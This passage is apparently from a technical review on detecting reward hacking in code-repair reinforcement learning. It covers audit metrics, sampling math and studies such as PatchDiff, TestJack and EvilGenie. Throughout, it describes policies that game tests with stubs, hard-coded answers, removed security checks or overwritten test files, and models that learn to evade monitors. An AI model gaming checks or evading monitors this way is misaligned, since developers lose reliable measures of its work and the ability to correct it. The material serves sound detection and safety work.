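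The tie-breaker needs particular care with GRPO. Suppose all eight rollouts pass and the four closest to the reference fix earn a bonus of 0.01. Those four get advantages of +1 and the other four get −1, so training pushes the policy away from the other four even though they are also correct repairs.

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which would keep the advantages in this example at ±0.005. But when Liu and colleagues removed that division in their tool-use experiment, the model failed to learn the required output format. A simpler option is to leave similarity out of training and use it only to choose among finished patches that have passed every other check.

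Without tests, the judge decides which patches are rewarded, and its mistakes directly affect training. It therefore makes sense to give the judge a trimmed reference fix, as Tencent does, and to give no reward for patches it rejects, as Sun and colleagues do. If too few groups contain an accepted repair, using easier tasks is safer than rewarding patches that compile, because a patch can get that reward by deleting the faulty line whenever that line stops the build.

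## How can one tell whether a trained model is being rewarded for empty fixes?

Even a careful order of checks can let some trivial edits through, and a trivial edit that passes every check receives the same reward as a real repair. A rising reward may therefore mean that the policy is repairing more bugs, or that it has found something easier that scores just as well. To tell which, developers can log a few simple facts about the rewarded patches and compare the reward with a measure not used in training.

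### What to measure during training

The most direct measure is the share of rewarded patches that change nothing except comments or formatting. Rajan uses a similar comparison to find patches that match the reference fix, ignoring spacing and comments and treating `return None` and `return` as the same. Finding empty edits requires comparing the patched code with the original code instead. In Python, the comparison should use syntax trees rather than text with the spaces removed, because changing a line's indentation can change what the program does. If the original code was faulty, any rewarded patch that this comparison finds proves that the reward is flawed.

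Developers can also measure the share of rewarded patches that only delete code, counting a line as deleted if the policy comments it out or replaces it with `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing. Some deletions are correct, so developers should compare this share with the share of reference fixes that only delete code. If 5% of the reference fixes and 40% of the rewarded patches only delete code, the policy has probably learned a shortcut.

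The spread of edit sizes can reveal habits that the average does not. If half the patches change no lines and the other half change 20, the average is 10, the same as if the policy made ordinary ten-line repairs. Logging the smallest tenth, the median and the largest tenth would show the problem. Edits that shrink to one or two lines whatever the task suggest that the policy is repeating a single change, while a growing number of very large edits suggests stubs or rewrites. There seems to be no published test of how early deletion shares or edit sizes would reveal hacking in code repair, so the case for logging them rests on reasoning and on their being easy to record.

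The table shows these measurements of the patches for `mean_known`, including the narrow patch that returns 0 only for the list `[None, None]`. The last column compares each patch with the reference fix on the inputs `[None, None, None]`, `[2, None, 4]` and `[7, None]`.

| Patch | Changes code, ignoring comments | Lines removed / added | Same results as the reference fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged code | No | 0 / 0 | No |
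| Comment | No | 0 / 0 | No |
| Stub | Yes | 7 / 1 | No |
| Wrong near-copy | Yes | 0 / 2 | No |
| Narrow patch | Yes | 0 / 1 | No |
| Different correct fix | Yes | 1 / 1 | Yes |

The first measurement detects the unchanged code and the comment, and the stub is recognizable by its size. The near-copy and the narrow patch look like ordinary small repairs, so developers can find them only by running the code.

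### Why the check must differ from the reward

A policy learns whatever raises its reward, so measuring success with the check that sets the reward shows only that the policy has learned to pass it. In Sun and colleagues' compile-only run, for example, only the separate judge showed that the policy had almost stopped repairing code.

The simplest warning sign is a growing gap between the rewarded measure and an independent one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow instructions and answer health questions, with a judge's score as the reward. They then added a bonus of 0.5 for a known irrelevant feature, such as praising one's own answer. At training step t, with N outputs, the gap is

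$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_i^{\text{rewarded}} - R_i^{\text{independent}}\right)$$

where the independent score leaves out the bonus. They also tracked the share of high-scoring outputs that contained the feature. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which smoothed versions of both numbers passed a threshold. For code repair, the second number could be the share of rewarded patches that are trivial edits. It is worth having both, because an independent test may simply be stricter than the reward, and then a gap exists from the first step without any hacking.

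Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. In five of those six, use of the rewarded feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps, so a developer who checks only every few hundred steps could miss the change. Hacking tended to start earlier when the feature was already relatively common among good answers. These experiments involved no code, but helpful comments often accompany good repairs, so a judge that favours comments might be especially easy to exploit.

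*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) introduces a coding task with an exact, independent measure of correctness. The policy must combine given numbers into a formula that reaches a target, and it can edit both the solution file and the test file. The reward depends on whether the tests pass. A separate program, whose result is not used in training, checks whether the formula solves the original puzzle. Any rollout that passes the tests but fails this separate check is a hack.

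A check is no longer independent once it is part of the reward. Wong and colleagues found that models could learn to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in them. Monitors that gave the policy more to learn from were better at suppressing hacking, but policies also evaded them more often. A developer who penalises flagged patches therefore needs another check that the policy has never trained against.

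Some projects already have more tests than the benchmark uses. SWE-bench normally runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang and colleagues, who built PatchDiff, ran every available test in each project and found that 7.8% of the patches counted as successes were wrong. PatchDiff also found many differences in behavior between generated patches and the original fixes that the full set of tests had missed, so running more of the existing tests is a good first check but an incomplete one.

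### How many patches to inspect

Developers can also read a random sample of rewarded patches. If a share p of them are trivial edits, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the inspector finds no trivial edits in 100 patches, the limit is 2.95%, so the rate could still be almost 3%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 patches with no trivial edits, and lowering it to 0.3% takes about 1,000. If the inspector finds one trivial edit among 100 patches, the limit rises to 4.7%.

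At SWE-RL's scale of 512 rollouts per step, a 3% rate of trivial edits would mean about 15 per step and 24,000 over the whole run.

The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every trivial edit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which applies the same rule to drug trials with no recorded side effects, advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. An inspector who recognises 60% of trivial edits and finds none in 100 patches can rule out only trivial-edit rates above 4.9%.

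It also assumes independent draws. Rollouts on the same task often make the same edit, so 100 patches from seven tasks contain much less information than 100 patches from 100 tasks. Taking one rewarded patch per task avoids this. The developer also needs to repeat the inspection as training continues, because hacking can start late, as it did at LinkedIn.

GRPO can amplify even a 3% rate of such edits. With 16 rollouts per task, about 39% of groups would contain at least one, and the update strongly reinforces it if no other rollout in the group earns a reward. *SimHack* (2026), a study of how to predict reward hacking before training, also warns that reinforcement learning can find rare hacks and quickly make them common. In its coding experiments, though, a higher starting rate didn't always lead to earlier hacking.

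Khalifa and colleagues show that a small rate of cheating in training data can have a large effect. They fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, keeping every solution that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these had cheated, so a random sample of 100 would have had about a 30% chance of containing no cheating. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but after this fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning it cheated on 96.3% of problems. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model almost never cheated, even after the same fine-tuning.

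### Running a patch beside the reference fix

The November 2026 version of Rajan's audit is the most detailed check of this kind on code-repair training data. Its main dataset contains 5,016 recorded attempts that developers used to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter coding agent. They had kept each attempt because its patch passed the task's tests. The training was supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, but the tests still determined what the model learned from, as a reward would.

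The method extends the idea behind PatchDiff:

1. A program compares the patch with the reference fix, ignoring spacing and comments, and sets aside any match.
2. A language model reads the bug report and both versions, and writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. It marks which inputs are cases that the bug report describes.
3. The script runs twice with the reference fix. The program discards any input that gives different results in the two runs, since random output would look like a real difference.
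4. The script runs with the patch, and the program records every remaining difference.
5. If the patch differs on a case from the bug report, a model reviewer decides whether it is a wrong fix, harmless or unclear.

Of the 873 patches, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference fix in at least one case, and 19.4% (169) did so in a case the bug report describes. The reviewer judged 60 of those 169 (6.9% of all patches) to be wrong fixes, 91 to be harmless, and 18 to be unclear. Patches were often judged harmless because only the order or format of the output differed. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference fix did.

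Counting every difference as a failure would overestimate the problem almost ninefold. Even in the described cases, only about a third of the differences came from wrong fixes.

The reviewer could accept a patch, but could reject one only if the script had found a difference, so it couldn't report a failure from reading alone. Its verdicts still depend on judgement. A second model, which didn't see the first one's answers, agreed on 56 of the 60 patches the first had called wrong and called another 32 wrong. The rate of wrong patches is 6.4% if both must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. All the reviewers were models from the same family that wrote the scripts, so they may miss the same errors.

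Rajan repeated the audit on R2E-Gym, another public training set, where 16.7% of 485 patches differed on a described case and the reviewer judged 5.4% to be wrong fixes. In a third set, released by NVIDIA, 2.3% of 384 rewarded rollouts were judged wrong. Rajan considers this a lower bound because some differences did not get a full review.

Few of the wrong patches were trivial edits. Some checked for the test inputs and returned hard-coded answers, some repaired only part of the fault, and some removed a security check. For two tasks in the NVIDIA set, however, the tests covered only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch could earn the full reward without addressing the reported bug.

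Wang and colleagues found a similar mixture when they examined PatchDiff's results. Of the 22 patches they judged incorrect, 11 repaired the reported fault but broke something else, six repaired only some cases, three made irrelevant changes and two contained other mistakes. One of the 11 resembles a silenced warning. In the mathematics library SymPy, creating a point with automatic evaluation turned off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, although the coordinates were real. The generated patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error but also let the program accept points with imaginary coordinates.

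### Why estimates of wrong passes vary

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much higher rate of wrong patches. Their system writes new tests for requirements that a patch may violate, and keeps a test only if the reference fix passes it. A second model then checks that the task requires the tested behaviour. They examined 4,487 patches and other solutions that had passed the tests of five benchmarks, and rejected 34.4% of them. The share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on a small set of very long tasks.

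On DeepSWE, a benchmark with tests written for it, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing solutions. Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 on the same benchmark, or 0.9%. The two audits examined different attempts and used different rules. Yao and colleagues reject a solution if it fails one valid new test, which may concern a requirement that the task only implies. Rajan counted a patch only if it differed on a stated requirement, two models then classified it as wrong, and a stricter review confirmed the error. The stricter review left another 15 patches undecided. A rate of wrong passes is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used, so it is safer to apply one rule throughout training and watch whether the rate rises.

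TestJack also runs every benchmark test on the unpatched code to find tests that a patch can pass without repairing anything. Reflection similarly tries a script that does nothing.

An unusually high pass rate on a group of tasks is weak evidence of hacking, so pass rates can't replace such checks. Rajan compared how 134 public SWE-bench submissions did on tasks whose tests had accepted a deliberately wrong patch and on other tasks of the same difficulty. The submissions passed the tasks with weak tests 28.6 percentage points more often, but most of that gap reflected how easy those tasks were to pass at all.

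### Added tests and judges can be wrong too

When an audit finds a wrong patch, adding a test to reject it can make the reward penalise correct repairs too. Rajan had a language model write such tests for weak SWE-bench tasks and ran them on the reference fixes. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. Some had simple programming mistakes, such as importing code from the wrong place, and others expected the opposite of what the documentation describes.

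A gate that discards any test the reference fix fails solves this part of the problem, but the remaining tests must also reject the wrong patch. Rajan asked a judge whether they would. With the gate in place, Rajan could check 42 of the judge's positive verdicts by running the tests, and 16 were wrong. In all 16 cases, the test passed with both the reference fix and the wrong patch. In a run without the gate, the judge reported that seven of eight weak tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

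Running each new test on both versions is a better check than asking a judge. Rajan's later system, which required this check, produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes confirmed in the first training set. For the other 34, no test met both conditions.

The audit's software also had bugs. One program applied the parts of a patch that fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. A monitor with this bug could report on code that the policy never wrote, so it should stop with an error if a patch doesn't apply completely.

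### Where judges do well

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, came to a more favourable view of judges. They gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems and let the agents read and edit the tests. To detect hacking, they checked the test files for changes, asked judges to read the solutions, and held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10.

On problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 caught every confirmed hack but raised one false alarm, while GPT-4.1 made no errors. The held-out tests added little. Across all problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were hacks, three relied on rules of thumb that don't solve the problem in general, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more of Claude Code's rule-of-thumb solutions passed the held-out tests as well.

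These findings differ from Rajan's mainly because the judges had different tasks. A judge in EvilGenie reads one short program and decides whether it is a genuine attempt. A list of copied answers is easy to see in a program that short. Rajan's judge had to predict how a test would behave on two versions of a large project, which depends on code outside the patch. Gabor and colleagues expect hacking to be harder to detect in larger code bases.

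Gabor and colleagues drew their held-out tests at random from the same collection as the visible tests, so both sets can miss the same cases. Rajan's scripts instead target the code that the patch changed.

The favourable result is also based on very few hacks. The paper lists 12 in its comparison of judges, and its counts suggest that only about four were on problems with clear requirements. If a judge misses none of four, its true miss rate could still be as high as 53%. People mainly reviewed solutions that a judge or an automatic check had flagged, so the results would probably not include a hack that every method missed.

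A judge in a code-repair reward can probably spot an obvious stub or a list of copied answers. It is much less reliable on patches like the near-copy of `mean_known`, where running the code on one extra input shows whether the bug is fixed.

### Does reward hacking spread to other behaviour?

Reward hacking may also lead to other misbehaviour, which would be a further reason to catch it early. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to hack the company's own coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this result at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained open models on contest problems with three deliberate loopholes. The models hacked the tests consistently, but other misbehaviour increased in only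 some runs and some evaluations.

Later results are also mixed. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two open models that frequently hacked their rewards but showed essentially no wider misbehaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that a model misbehaved severely, including by carrying out simulated cyberattacks, when doing so could raise its score, but appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader.

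All of these studies looked at models that learned to game tests or graders, for example by overwriting test files. None trained a policy on cosmetic edits, so they don't show that a model rewarded for adding comments would start to misbehave elsewhere.
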